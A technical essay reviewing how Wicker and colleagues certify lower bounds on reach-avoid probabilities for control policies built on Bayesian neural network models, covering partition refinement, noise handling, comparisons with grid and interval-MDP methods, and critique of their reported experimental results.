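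Zeros then spread backward. If every output box from a cell touches a cell with value 0, that cell also gets 0, and the cells that lead to it may too. A puck in open space, several steps from any danger, can end up with no guarantee. Wicker and colleagues found overly conservative values for a large portion of the starting states in another layout with larger obstacles.

A lower bound of 0 is therefore not evidence that a state is dangerous. In the 2023 experiment with a three-layer network, Wicker and colleagues raised the bound in many cells from 0 to above 0.6 just by using more samples.

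### What more computation can recover

Sampling more weights reduces only the loss from uncovered weights. This loss disappears for a finite list of networks once the program has tested them all, but some of it always remains for a Gaussian posterior. In their 2023 paper on adversarial inputs, Wicker and colleagues name the need to bound and partition weight space as the main limitation of their approach.

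Tighter propagation methods can shrink oversized output boxes. For a network with fixed weights and suitable activation functions, mixed-integer programming can find the exact output range, given enough time. Batten and colleagues point out that this method does not carry over directly to weight intervals, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply each other. Their algorithms use linear bound propagation.

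More samples and tighter propagation do not recover the probability lost to noise, because the method discards the noise outside the box and assumes the worst noise inside it. Suppose a single known network in one dimension has an output two standard deviations inside the edge of the goal, with an obstacle just beyond the edge. The true probability of landing in the goal is 0.977. A noise box with $\eta=0.99$ extends past the edge, so the certified value is 0. With $\eta=0.95$, the box just fits and the certified value is 0.95.

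Dividing the noise into smaller boxes would recover most of the difference. The program would multiply the probability of each small box by the worst certified value it can lead to, and add up the results. In this example, intervals a quarter of a standard deviation wide, out to four standard deviations on each side, give 0.977. But the puck has four state dimensions, and 32 intervals in each make about a million noise boxes per network and cell, so a program would have to use far fewer. Very small noise boxes would gain little anyway, because the spread of starting states within a cell already widens every output box.

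## How does the bound depend on the partition?

A cell's certified value must hold for every state in the cell, so it cannot exceed the success probability from the worst state. It can be much lower, because the algorithm counts an outcome for a weight vector only if that weight vector produces it from every state in the cell.

### One weight vector for every state

Suppose a cell contains two states, a and b, with one time step left and no noise. The posterior has two equally likely weight vectors. The first sends a to the goal and b into an obstacle, and the second does the reverse. The true reach-avoid probability is 0.5 from either state. But neither weight vector sends both states to the goal, so the certified value of the cell is 0.

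In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues prove the inequality behind this example. For a cell $q$ and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs,

$$P_{\text{safe}}(q,Y)\ \le\ \inf_{x\in q}\Pr_{w}\big[f^w(x)\in Y\big].$$

The algorithm bounds the left-hand side, but a lower bound on the right-hand side would be enough to bound the reach-avoid probability. The gap between the two sides can be close to 1. For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely weight vectors and each fails from a different state in the cell. Then every state succeeds with probability at least 0.99, but the left-hand side is 0. Computing a separate bound for each weight interval does not help, because this also takes the worst state for each interval before averaging over the intervals.

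Splitting the cell so that a and b lie in different cells does help, because each new cell then gets the value 0.5. If a program needs a single value for the original cell, it can use the smaller of the two, since the bound has to hold for each state separately. In their aircraft test, Wicker and colleagues used the union bound to combine the results for input sets made up of three boxes. The union bound is right for probabilistic safety, but here it would give 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 again.

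### Splitting a cell in the one-dimensional example

In the earlier example, where each step multiplies the state by a weight near 0.4, the order of "for all states" and "with probability" does not loosen the bound, because a weight that brings the largest state in a cell into the goal $[0,1)$ also brings in all the smaller ones. One step from the end, the cell $[2,3)$ has a low value because of its worst states. The system reaches the goal with probability 0.975 from state 2, but only about 0.093 from states just below 3.

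Splitting $[2,3)$ in half separates these states. For $[2,2.5)$, the upper limit on the weight rises from 0.3167 to $0.95/2.5=0.38$, and the certified value rises from 0.047 to $0.99\times0.3446\approx0.341$. The half $[2.5,3)$ still contains the worst states and stays at 0.047. Narrowing the cell that starts at 2 gives the following values:

| Cell | Certified value, one step left | Lowest true probability in the cell |
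|---|---|---|
| $[2,3)$ | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| $[2,2.5)$ | 0.341 | 0.500 |
| $[2,2.25)$ | 0.665 | 0.809 |
| $[2,2.1)$ | 0.844 | 0.933 |
| Limit of small cells at 2 | 0.924 | 0.975 |

With two steps left, splitting the other cells also raises the bound. If every safe cell is split in half, the interval-by-interval form gives a lower bound of about 0.98 for both halves of $[2,3)$, compared with 0.918 for the undivided cell.

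### Does a finer partition always help?

It does under three conditions: the program uses IBP, keeps the same disjoint weight intervals for every cell, and credits each interval separately. Let $K$ be the certified values on a partition, and let $K'$ be the values after splitting some of its cells. Then for every new cell $q'$ inside an old cell $q$,

$$K'_k(q')\ge K_k(q)\quad\text{at every time step } k.$$

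The proof works backward from the horizon. At step $N$, a part of a goal cell is still in the goal, and all other old cells have the value 0. Now suppose the inequality holds at step $k+1$. IBP computes minima and maxima over boxes, adds them up and applies increasing functions, so a smaller input box can only give a smaller output box. For weight interval $j$, the new output box $\bar X'_j$ therefore lies inside the old one, $\bar X_j$, and

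$$\kappa'_j=\min_{x\in\bar X'_j}K'_{k+1}(z'(x))\ \ge\ \min_{x\in\bar X'_j}K_{k+1}(z(x))\ \ge\ \min_{x\in\bar X_j}K_{k+1}(z(x))=\kappa_j .$$

Here $z'$ assigns states to the new cells. The interval probabilities and the noise factor have not changed, so the sum cannot fall. The argument also applies to a neural-network policy if IBP bounds its control inputs. If the policy is a table, the new cells must keep the old cell's control input until the program finds a better one.

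LBP has no such guarantee, because it uses new straight lines for every interval. Take a network with output $\max(x,0)-x$, which is never negative. A common rule bounds $\max(x,0)$ from below by the line $x$ if the interval reaches at least as far above 0 as below it, and by 0 otherwise. On $[-1,1.1]$ the lower bound is $x$, which gives the exact lower limit 0. On the smaller interval $[-1,0.9]$ the lower bound is 0, and the lower limit drops to −0.9. A program can prevent this by keeping the old cell's limits wherever they are tighter.

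Algorithm 1 of Wicker and colleagues doesn't meet the conditions either. It draws new weight intervals for each cell, so a smaller cell can get a lower certified value by chance. Its threshold rule can reduce the value much more. In the one-dimensional example with $\rho_x=1.6$, the best value within reach of the cell $[3,4)$ with two steps left is that of $[1,2)$, so $v_1=0.924$ and the certified value is 0.878. If only $[1,2)$ is split in half, the half $[1,1.5)$ has the value 0.99 with one step left and lies within reach, so $v_1$ rises to 0.99. Only weights up to 0.3625 bring all of $[3,4)$ below 1.5, and they have probability 0.2266. The certified value of $[3,4)$ therefore falls to $0.99\times0.99\times0.2266\approx0.222$. With the interval-by-interval form, the same split raises it from 0.880 to 0.895.

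With fixed thresholds, refining the partition cannot lower the bound if there are two bands, but it can if there are more. This is because a finer partition may raise some of an interval's values above the upper end of its band, and the interval then contributes nothing to the bound.

The new partition also has to split the old cells, because smaller cells that cut across them can lower the bound. With cells of width 0.5, state 1.3 lies in $[1,1.5)$ and has value 0.99 one step before the horizon. With cells of width 0.4 starting at 0, the cell $[0.8,1.2)$ straddles the edge of the goal, so it has value 0 at the horizon. The usable goal shrinks to $[0,0.8)$, and the value at state 1.3 falls to 0.906.

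### What small cells cannot recover

As the cells shrink, the certified value at state 2 approaches 0.924, below the true probability of 0.975. This loss comes from the noise box, which does not shrink with the cells. Over several steps, the loss can make the bound useless.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) includes a test case in which the state is a single number and each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The system starts anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true probability that it does so is 0.988 from the worst starting state. With $\eta=0.99$, the noise box reaches 0.258 in each direction. A state can have a positive certified value only if every state within 0.258 of it has one at the next step, so the set of states with positive values shrinks by 0.258 at each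 end with every step back. With four steps left, the set is empty and the certified value is 0 everywhere, even with infinitely small cells.

Choosing another noise level hardly helps. For the starting state 0.25, ten noise boxes may reach at most 0.75 in total, or 0.075 each. The noise stays within 0.075 with probability 0.547, and $0.547^{10}$ is about 0.002. The example is unfavourable to the method because no policy pushes the state back towards the middle, but a similar problem arises when a puck drifts past an obstacle.

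Laurenti and Lahijanian instead use the Gaussian distribution itself to bound the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell, which in effect divides the noise along the cell borders. Their lower bound is about 0.75 with cells of width 0.1 and 0.975 with cells of width 0.02. They prove that bounds of this kind converge to the exact probability in all states as a uniform grid becomes finer, if the transition probabilities change smoothly with the state.

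The certified values $K_k$ have no such convergence result. Smaller cells do not recover the probability of weights that no interval covers, and a weight interval of positive width keeps the output box wide even when the cell is a single point. Smaller cells help more with a finite list of networks and a zero weight margin, because each network's IBP box then shrinks to its exact output as the cell shrinks to a point. If the program also tests every network and divides the noise ever more finely, the loss remains only in cells at the edges of the regions. However, deep networks may need very small cells. In the earlier example of ten layers that together return their two inputs unchanged, IBP makes the box 32 times too wide, and offsetting this would take $32^2$, or about a thousand, times as many cells.

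### Error bounds for classical grids

Research on grids for stochastic systems offers explicit error bounds, which the BNN method lacks. Abate, Katoen and colleagues, in *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, pick one representative state in each cell and use its transition probabilities for the whole cell. This turns the system into a finite Markov chain, a process that jumps between cells with fixed probabilities. They prove that the chain's probability of staying in a safe set converges to the true one as the cells shrink. Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification*, build on this result to choose the grid. For a safe set $A$, they state the error bound as

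$$|p-p_{\text{grid}}|\le N\,h\,\mathcal L(A)\,\delta .$$

Here $p$ is the true probability, $p_{\text{grid}}$ is the chain's probability, $\mathcal L(A)$ is the volume of the safe set and $\delta$ is the largest cell diameter. The Lipschitz constant $h$ limits how fast the density of the next state changes as the current state moves. Two states in the same cell are at most $\delta$ apart, so their next-state densities differ by at most $h\delta$ at any point. Integrating over $A$ gives a difference of at most $h\,\mathcal L(A)\,\delta$ in the value function. Each of the $N$ steps adds at most this much error, so $|p - p_{\text{grid}}| \le N h\,\mathcal L(A)\,\delta$.

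The chain's probability may be too high or too low, so a guaranteed lower bound requires subtracting the whole error. Users usually choose the acceptable error first and derive the grid from it. The software tool in *FAUST$^2$* (2014) takes the horizon and the largest acceptable error as inputs. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) still computes the cell size this way, dividing the acceptable error by the product of horizon, Lipschitz constant and volume.

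These bounds can be very pessimistic. In the one-dimensional example, $h$ is about 34 over the safe set, and the safe set and goal have a combined volume of 4, so the same argument gives an error bound of $136\,\delta$ per step. With one step left, the true value function changes by at most about 1.3 per unit of state, roughly a hundredth of 136. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 over two steps with this bound would require about 16,000 cells between 1 and 4.

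Small noise makes the problem worse. For a single network with Gaussian noise in $n$ dimensions, the usual estimate of $h$ grows like $1/\sigma^{n+1}$. Halving the puck's noise would multiply this estimate by 32 and require cells 32 times narrower in each of four dimensions, or about a million times as many cells. By contrast, less noise at a fixed noise level $\eta$ shrinks the noise box, which cannot lower the certified values $K_k$ when the program credits each interval separately. The BNN method therefore gives up convergence but can produce useful bounds on a coarse grid when the noise is small.

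### The number of cells

Wicker and colleagues point out that the program has to certify $N\,m^n$ single steps for a horizon of $N$ steps and $m$ cells in each of $n$ dimensions. Each certification involves passing many weight intervals through the network. The puck's state has four dimensions, so halving the cell width in each makes 16 times as many cells.

The paper lists discretisations of 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 (30,625 cells) for the two layouts with rectangular obstacles and 25 × 25 × 3 × 3 (5,625 cells) for the zigzag layout. The first two numbers refer to position and the last two to velocity. These grids seem inconsistent with the stated velocity cell width of 0.08. Five cells of that width span 0.4, but the clipped velocity range is 0.6 wide and needs eight. A 35 × 35 × 8 × 8 grid has 78,400 cells. The listed numbers may describe only the policy table, with a finer grid used for certification.

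The factor $N$ is partly avoidable. If the policy and the weight intervals stay the same at every time step, the output boxes do too. The program can then compute the boxes once and only look up new certified values at each step. For 30,625 cells and 500 networks, the boxes take up about one gigabyte.

Unlike classical grids, the method also does not need a transition probability for every pair of cells. With 30,625 cells, there are about 940 million pairs.

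### Dividing some dimensions more finely than others

The puck's grid is much coarser in velocity than in position, which limits the benefit of smaller position cells. Each step changes the position by 0.35 times the velocity, so from a cell 0.02 wide in position and 0.08 wide in velocity, the next positions span $0.02+0.35\times0.08=0.048$ along each axis, before any noise. Halving the position width reduces this span to 0.038, while halving the velocity width reduces it to 0.034 for the same number of extra cells.

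Leaving velocity undivided would cut the grid to 1,225 cells, but the next positions would then span 0.23, more than eleven position cells. The bound would also have to allow for a new worst-case velocity at every step, so a puck's steady speed towards the goal would not raise it. Leaving a dimension undivided is safe, since the result is still a lower bound, but the bound stays nearly as tight only if that dimension barely affects where the system goes next.

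### Cells at the edge of a region

The value function jumps at the edge of an obstacle, so Abate and colleagues prove their smoothness result only inside the safe set. A reach-avoid problem has another jump at the edge of the goal. The conservative treatment of cells that straddle an edge, described earlier, enlarges the obstacles on the grid and shrinks the goal.

With cells 0.02 wide, a square goal 0.1 wide contains 25 position cells if it lines up with the grid. If it is misaligned in both directions, it contains 16 whole cells, which cover 64 percent of its area. An obstacle of the same size, misaligned in the same way, grows from 0.1 to 0.12 wide in both directions, which can close a narrow gap.

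Grid lines along the edges of the regions avoid this loss. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022), which studies ordinary neural networks with Gaussian noise, assumes such a grid. Rectangular cells cannot follow the edges in the puck's zigzag layout, because the obstacles are triangles. But a program can cut a cell along the slanted edge and send the smallest box around each piece through the network, as Wicker and colleagues suggest for input sets that are not boxes. The result still holds for every state in the piece. If the program keeps a rectangular grid, smaller cells reduce the loss, since halving the cell width roughly halves the total area of the cells that straddle an edge.

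### Splitting only where it matters

A uniform grid has most of its cells where small cells bring little benefit. Soudjani and Abate replace the global Lipschitz constant with one for each pair of cells, so each cell has its own error estimate. Their algorithm can then use large cells where the transition density changes slowly. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes such adaptive grids as a way to mitigate the shortcomings of the global error bound.

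Adams and colleagues also take the task into account. They compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of success from each cell and on each transition probability. They score each cell by multiplying the gap between its success bounds by the total uncertainty of the transitions into it. Their program then splits the highest-scoring cells, each along the dimension that the network may stretch most, and recomputes the bounds. For a simulated car with three state dimensions overtaking an obstacle, the final partition had about 10,000 cells, roughly a fifth of what a uniform grid at the finest resolution would need. The small cells were concentrated in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle.

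The BNN method can't use this score directly, because it has no upper bounds to distinguish cells that splitting would help from cells that it wouldn't. The program could use simulated trajectories instead, splitting cells from which most simulations succeed despite a low certified value, along with the cells reached from them. A misleading simulation would waste computing time but could not make the bound invalid. If the program also meets the three conditions for monotone refinement, a badly chosen split cannot lower the bound either.

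## What have the experiments certified, for learned policies and for policies chosen to raise the bound?

The certified values depend on the policy as well as the partition. A policy that stays far from obstacles leaves room for oversized output boxes, so it can have a much higher bound than one that passes close to them. Wicker and colleagues therefore use the bound both to choose and to check policies. Their experiments, published between 2021 and 2024, compare policies chosen this way with policies trained only for reward.

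### Choosing the control input inside the recursion

The recursion computes a cell's value for one control input. To choose a policy, the program repeats this for several inputs and keeps the best. With each weight interval credited separately, the value of a safe cell becomes

$$K^*_k(q)=\max_{u}\ \eta^n\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(\hat H_j)\,\kappa_j(u),$$

where $\kappa_j(u)$ is the smallest value of $K^*_{k+1}$ in the output box for interval $j$ and input $u$. The best input becomes the policy's entry for cell $q$ at time step $k$. The resulting policy is a table that applies the same input throughout a cell, so the range of control inputs shrinks to a single point. This removes one cause of the zeros behind the obstacle, where a neural policy's range of inputs could include pushing straight ahead.

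Wicker and colleagues call a policy maximally certified if no other policy has a higher bound at time 0 in any cell. Choosing the inputs backward in time produces such a policy because raising a value at step $k+1$ can't lower any value at step $k$. The program can therefore maximise each cell's value separately.

This argument fails for three or more fixed value bands. A better input in one cell can raise that cell's value above the upper end of a band. A weight interval that leads there may then contribute nothing, which lowers the bound in another cell. Wicker and colleagues state their theorem for any number of bands, but the theorem is guaranteed only for two bands with a fixed threshold or for the interval-by-interval form.

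The policy with the highest certified bound may not have the highest true probability of success. Suppose the puck can pass an obstacle through a narrow gap, with a true probability of 0.95 and a certified bound of 0, or take a longer route, with a true probability of 0.85 and a certified bound of 0.6. Maximizing the bound selects the longer route. Wicker and colleagues do not claim global optimality, but they point out that the true probability is at least as high as the improved bound.

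### Searching over 100 forces

For the puck, the program tries 100 force vectors spread evenly over the square of permitted forces. If they are the midpoints of a 10 × 10 grid, each component takes the values −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. Neighbouring forces produce next velocities that differ by only 0.014, less than a fifth of the width of a velocity cell, so a finer grid of forces would probably add little.

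The next position depends only on the current position and velocity, not on the force. With one step left, all 100 forces are therefore equally good under the true dynamics, and any difference between their scores comes from errors in the learned model. The choice of force starts to matter with two steps left.

Algorithm 2 scores each force by its average worst next-step value. It starts with a force of zero and a best score of 0, and replaces the force only when it finds a higher score. In a cell where every force scores 0, the puck therefore coasts, even if the learned policy would have steered it to the goal. Keeping the learned policy's force in these cells would be a better default, and the bound would remain valid because the certified value there is already 0.

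The search tries 100 forces in each of 30,625 cells at each of 50 time steps, which makes 153 million combinations and takes about 38 billion network evaluations. Wicker and colleagues report that this search took 8 hours on 90 processor cores, and that certifying a given policy took 6 hours. Training the model and the initial policy took about 10 minutes. Surprisingly, trying 100 forces took only a third longer than checking one, and they do not explain why. Perhaps the search program computed each output box once and reused it at every time step.

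### Training a neural policy

A table of inputs becomes too large when the system has many state or control dimensions. With ten values per control dimension, the puck has 100 candidate forces, and a machine with six controls would have a million. Wicker and colleagues therefore also train neural networks as policies.

In the 2021 version, Wicker and colleagues proposed gradient descent on the usual reward together with the certified bound, which they described as differentiable. Algorithm 1's bound depends on the output box only through which cells the box touches. The box's limits change smoothly with the policy's parameters, but a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the touched cells the same, so the bound's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore needs a smoother substitute.

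In the 2023 version, Wicker and colleagues use distances instead. For a threshold $p_t$, let $A_k$ be the set of states whose certified value at the next step is at least $p_t$, and $R_k$ the set of states whose value is at most $1-p_t$. The program predicts the next state with several networks drawn from the posterior. If $\bar y$ is their average prediction and $d$ is the distance from a point to a set, a loss that serves the stated purpose is

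$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,d(\bar y,A_k)-(1-\alpha)\,d(\bar y,R_k),\qquad \alpha=0.25.$$

Minimising this loss moves the next state towards the good states and away from the bad ones, with $\alpha=0.25$ giving more weight to avoiding the bad ones. The printed formula has both signs reversed, so minimising it would do the opposite. It also sums the networks' predictions instead of averaging them, so ten networks that each predict a position of 0.1 would give 1.0.

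Averaging the predictions also causes a problem, because the average may lie in the goal even when no single network's prediction does. Computing the distances for each network and then averaging the distances would avoid this.

The program trains one policy network per time step, working backward, and starts each from the parameters of the network for the following step. To make the policy work for a whole neighbourhood of states, the program uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the worst loss in a small ball around each training state, and minimises that limit. Mistakes in training can produce a policy with a poor bound but cannot make the certificate invalid, because Algorithm 1 checks the finished policy.

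### The 2021 experiments

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks. In the first, the system had to reach a small box near the origin of an open plane. The second added an obstacle directly in the way, and the third, called Zigzag, required a path between five triangles. The simplest systems were the puck, a car with two position coordinates and a heading, and a hovercraft that also had to control its altitude. Two simulated robots, one with a ball and one with wheels, had larger state spaces.

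The models and policies were trained together, on data collected with the planning method of Chua and colleagues. At each step, the planner sampled thousands of random sequences of control inputs, used the model to predict where each would lead over the next 3 to 10 steps, and applied the first input of the best sequence. The BNNs had one hidden layer, with 64 units for the simpler systems and 128 for the robots. VOGN, a variational method, fitted a Gaussian posterior over the weights.

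For three combinations of task and system, Wicker and colleagues compared the average certified value with the success rate in simulations of the same model:

| Task and system | Learned policy, simulated | Learned policy, certified | Chosen policy, simulated | Chosen policy, certified | One-step noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane, puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
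| Zigzag, car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 | 0.970 |
| Open plane, hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.951 |

The noise ceiling in the last column is $0.99^n$, the highest value that a cell outside the goal can have. The hovercraft's ceiling uses the five state dimensions listed in the supplement, although the equations there show only four.

For the learned policies, the bound fell short of the simulated success rate by 0.21 to 0.33. Choosing the policy to raise the bound reduced this gap to about 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft, and to 0.145 for the car. The puck also succeeded more often in simulation under the new policy. According to Wicker and colleagues, the learned policy sometimes pushed too weakly in one direction, and the new one corrected this.

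The test was easy because Wicker and colleagues used only starting states close to the goal, taken from the part of the state space that they had verified. The bound has lost little noise probability at these states. The comparison leaves out states that are far from the goal or behind an obstacle. It also leaves out the obstacle task, where the bound was 0 in some cells.

Each simulated success rate comes from 100 trajectories, so the estimates are also imprecise. A system with a true success rate of 0.97 would succeed on all 100 trajectories about one time in 20, so the hovercraft's gap of 0.03 could be sampling error alone. The puck's rates of 0.738 and 0.986 cannot come from a single set of 100 trajectories, so they are presumably averages over several sets.

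The puck's certified value of 0.960 is very close to its ceiling. A simple explanation is that some of the starting cells were already in the goal, where the certified value is 1 by definition. If none were, the algorithm must have lost almost nothing except the discarded noise. Every starting cell would have to be one step from the goal, and the accepted weight intervals would have to cover 99.9 percent of the posterior. For this network's 708 weights, a single interval around the posterior mean would need to extend about 4.8 standard deviations on each side in every weight and still send the whole cell into the goal, which is possible only if the posterior is very narrow.

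### The 2023 and 2024 experiments

The later paper, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, focuses on the puck and covers the whole state space instead of selected starting states. It uses three layouts: one obstacle between start and goal, the same obstacle with two more that block off one side, and the zigzag of five triangles. The main results use a network with 50 hidden units, a posterior sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a horizon of 50 steps.

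Wicker and colleagues give the simulated success rate, the average certified value over all cells, and the coverage, which is the share of cells with a value above zero. Dividing the average by the coverage gives the average over the covered cells alone, shown in the last column:

| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Coverage | Average over covered cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
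| One obstacle | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| One obstacle | Chosen | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
| Three obstacles | Chosen | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
| Zigzag | Chosen | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. Wicker and colleagues say in their introduction that certified probabilities became eight to nine times higher in one navigation task, but no ratio in the table is close to that.

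In the two layouts with rectangular obstacles, most of the improvement came from higher values in covered cells. Coverage rose by less than a third, while the average over covered cells more than doubled. In the zigzag layout, the improvement came from wider coverage. The learned policy had a high bound in a fifth of the cells and no guarantee in the rest. The chosen policy extended the guarantee to 91 percent of the cells, but with lower values on average, probably because many of the newly covered cells are further from the goal.

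The simulated success rates don't depend on how the program computed the bound, so they show that the policies themselves improved. In the layout with one obstacle, the failure rate fell from 21 percent to 6 percent. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the learned policy's training reward, which was the distance moved towards the goal minus a penalty for being near an obstacle. Crossing an obstacle could therefore increase the total reward if it shortened the route. The recursion gives any state inside an obstacle the value 0, so a shorter route can't make up for a collision. However, the learned policies failed about one time in five, which makes them a weak baseline. A planner with a harsher penalty for collisions might have closed part of the gap without using the bound.

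The table's simulated success rates and average bounds probably describe different starting states. The trajectories that Wicker and colleagues plot all begin at the task's usual starting point, while the average bound counts every cell equally, including corners that the puck would rarely visit. The difference between the two columns therefore does not measure how conservative the bound is.

It is also unclear whether the simulations used the BNN or the true dynamics. The text describes trajectories of the BNN, but one figure caption refers to the real environment, meaning the equations that generated the training data. Only success in the true dynamics would be evidence that the model is accurate. One network's predictions were compared directly with the true dynamics. After 10 passes through the training data, its predicted trajectories went badly wrong within ten steps. After 250 and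 1,500 passes, they came close to the true path, and the certified values also rose.

### Network depth and posterior

To test the effect of depth, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units per layer and certified a learned policy with each network. The average bound over half of the state space was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight samples for the three-layer network raised its average to 0.867 and took 1.5 times as long.

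The deepest network thus had a higher bound than the shallowest, though with more samples. Much of the drop in the bound that seemed to come from depth must have come from weights the first run did not cover, since more samples cannot make an individual output box smaller. Running all three networks with the larger number of samples would have separated the two effects.

The one-layer result is hard to compare with the main experiment. An average of 0.811 over half of the state space means an average of at least 0.405 over all of it, even if every other cell is 0. The learned policy in the main experiment reached only 0.212 in the same layout. The small network may have tighter output boxes, because each output adds up 12 uncertain terms instead of 50, but the two experiments also used different learned policies. Wicker and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

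In the layout with one obstacle, the learned policy's average bound was 0.399 with a variational posterior and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The chosen policies' averages were similar under the two methods, at 0.762 and 0.789. The variational posterior had 5 to 10 times less uncertainty, and variational methods tend to understate uncertainty, so the higher bound is not evidence that the policy is safer.

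### Averages above the noise ceiling

The average over covered cells exceeds the one-step ceiling of 0.961 for both the chosen policy with one obstacle (0.976) and the learned policy in the zigzag layout (0.979). For the chosen policy with three obstacles, it is just below the ceiling, at 0.957. These averages would be high even if every covered cell were one step from the goal, and most cells must be further away. Under the true dynamics, a puck at rest 0.1 from the goal needs at least four steps to reach it, even at full force, which lowers the ceiling to 0.851.

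Cells inside the goal have the value 1 and can raise an average above the ceiling. In the zigzag layout, this explains the average if about 9 percent of all cells lie in the goal. With one obstacle, 33 percent would have to lie there. But goal cells have the value 1 under every policy, so the learned policy's average of 0.212 means that at most 21 percent of the cells lie in the goal. This limits the chosen policy's average to about 0.785, even if every other covered cell is one step from the goal and loses only the discarded noise. The reported average is 0.789, and the small difference is larger than rounding can explain.

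Wicker and colleagues give no explanation in the journal version. The program may have stored Algorithm 2's best score, which omits the noise factor, as the cell's certified value. The value for a cell ten steps from the goal would then be too high by a factor of at least 1.5. Alternatively, the program may have used a noise level $\eta$ much closer to 1 than the stated 0.99. For instance, if all the covered cells in the layout with one obstacle were ten steps from the goal, $\eta$ would have to be at least 0.9994.

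Storing these scores would also affect the comparison between policies. If the program scored learned policies with Algorithm 1 and chosen policies with the averages from Algorithm 2, part of the rise from 0.212 to 0.789 would come from the change of formula. Algorithm 2 uses each sampled network's own worst value, which gives a higher result than a single threshold even when the noise factor is included. Recertifying the chosen policy with Algorithm 1 would show how much of the rise comes from the policy. Both papers link to public code, which should show which formula and noise level the programs used.

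The 2021 hovercraft result does not support such a firm conclusion. Its starting states were close to the goal, so the required 40 percent of starting cells (25 percent if the state has four dimensions) may well have been inside the goal. The test would then be weaker evidence about the method, because much of the average would come from cells where there was nothing to certify.

More recent work on certified controllers studies other kinds of model, so it does not confirm or correct these numbers. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) computes reach-avoid probabilities from samples of a system's behaviour, and reports that using only 1,000 samples made the probability intervals much wider and the guarantees weaker. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller together with a neural network that certifies it, for continuous-time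 systems with random disturbances.

### One step in many dimensions

Wicker and colleagues describe the 2021 method as suitable for problems with more than ten dimensions. The only such problem in that paper is the wheeled robot, with 23 state dimensions and two controls. For this robot they certified only that a single step does not take it away from the goal, a condition that a robot standing still also meets. The largest system for which they report a bound on reaching the goal over several steps is the ball robot, with eight state dimensions and two controls. They kept its grid manageable by dividing only the dimensions that matter for safety.

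In the later paper, Wicker and colleagues extend the puck to more dimensions and report a lower bound of 0.5 at 48 dimensions, again for one step. Each position coordinate comes with a velocity and a force, so 48 dimensions in total would mean 16 of each. They set a nearby intermediate goal and move it along after each step, instead of requiring the puck to reach the final goal. The intermediate goal avoids a grid over the whole state space, which would need more than four billion cells for 32 state dimensions even with only two intervals per dimension.

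The noise box accounts for much of the missing probability in this test. The one-step ceiling is 0.725 with 32 state dimensions, or 0.617 if the 48 dimensions do not include the forces. Raising $\eta$ to 0.999 would have lifted either ceiling to at least 0.95 with little drawback.

One-step bounds can be combined into a multi-step guarantee only if each certificate holds for every state in the previous intermediate goal. Even then the bounds multiply, so ten steps with a bound of 0.5 each give a combined bound below 0.001. The test does show that bound propagation gives usable results for one step of a large system. On a 12-dimensional version of the puck, Wicker and colleagues also varied the network's width up to 1,000 hidden units and found that training a neural policy greatly improved the one-step bound. They say that certifying the entire state space of such systems is computationally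 infeasible, so the multi-step guarantees for the puck are still limited to its original four state dimensions.

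## How does the method compare with other ways of bounding the same probability?

The BNN recursion keeps one number per cell and counts as failure everything it cannot certify. Other methods keep more information about each step, replace the grid with a single function, or give up the guarantee for whole cells. Most of them also assume a simpler model than a BNN.

### Interval Markov decision processes

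An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) also divides the state space into cells, and treats the unsafe region as one more cell with value 0. For every control input and every pair of cells $q$ and $q'$, it stores a lower limit $\check P(q,q')$ and an upper limit $\hat P(q,q')$ on the probability of moving from $q$ to $q'$. The limits have to hold for every state in $q$. The lower bound $L_k(q)$ on the value of a safe cell then assumes the worst distribution that the limits allow:

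$$L_k(q)=\min_t\sum_{q'}t_{q'}L_{k+1}(q')\quad\text{with}\quad \check P(q,q')\le t_{q'}\le\hat P(q,q'),\quad \sum_{q'}t_{q'}=1.$$

A program solves this by sorting the cells by value. It assigns every cell its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the cells with the lowest values first, up to their upper limits.

Requiring the transition probabilities to add up to 1 can raise the bound considerably. Suppose a system moves to cells of value 1 with probability at least 0.7, and the upper limits on the transition probabilities rule out moves to cells with a value below 0.5. The remaining 0.3 must go to cells with a value of at least 0.5, so it adds at least 0.15, and the bound is 0.85. A method that discards the remaining probability gets a bound of 0.7.

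For a BNN, this argument needs upper limits on the probability of moving to each low-valued cell and to the unsafe region. Weight intervals can provide them. If $g_j(q')$ is the largest probability with which the noise carries any network output from weight interval $\hat H_j$ into $q'$, a valid upper limit is

$$\hat P(q,q')=\sum_jP(\hat H_j)\,g_j(q')+\Big(1-\sum_jP(\hat H_j)\Big).$$

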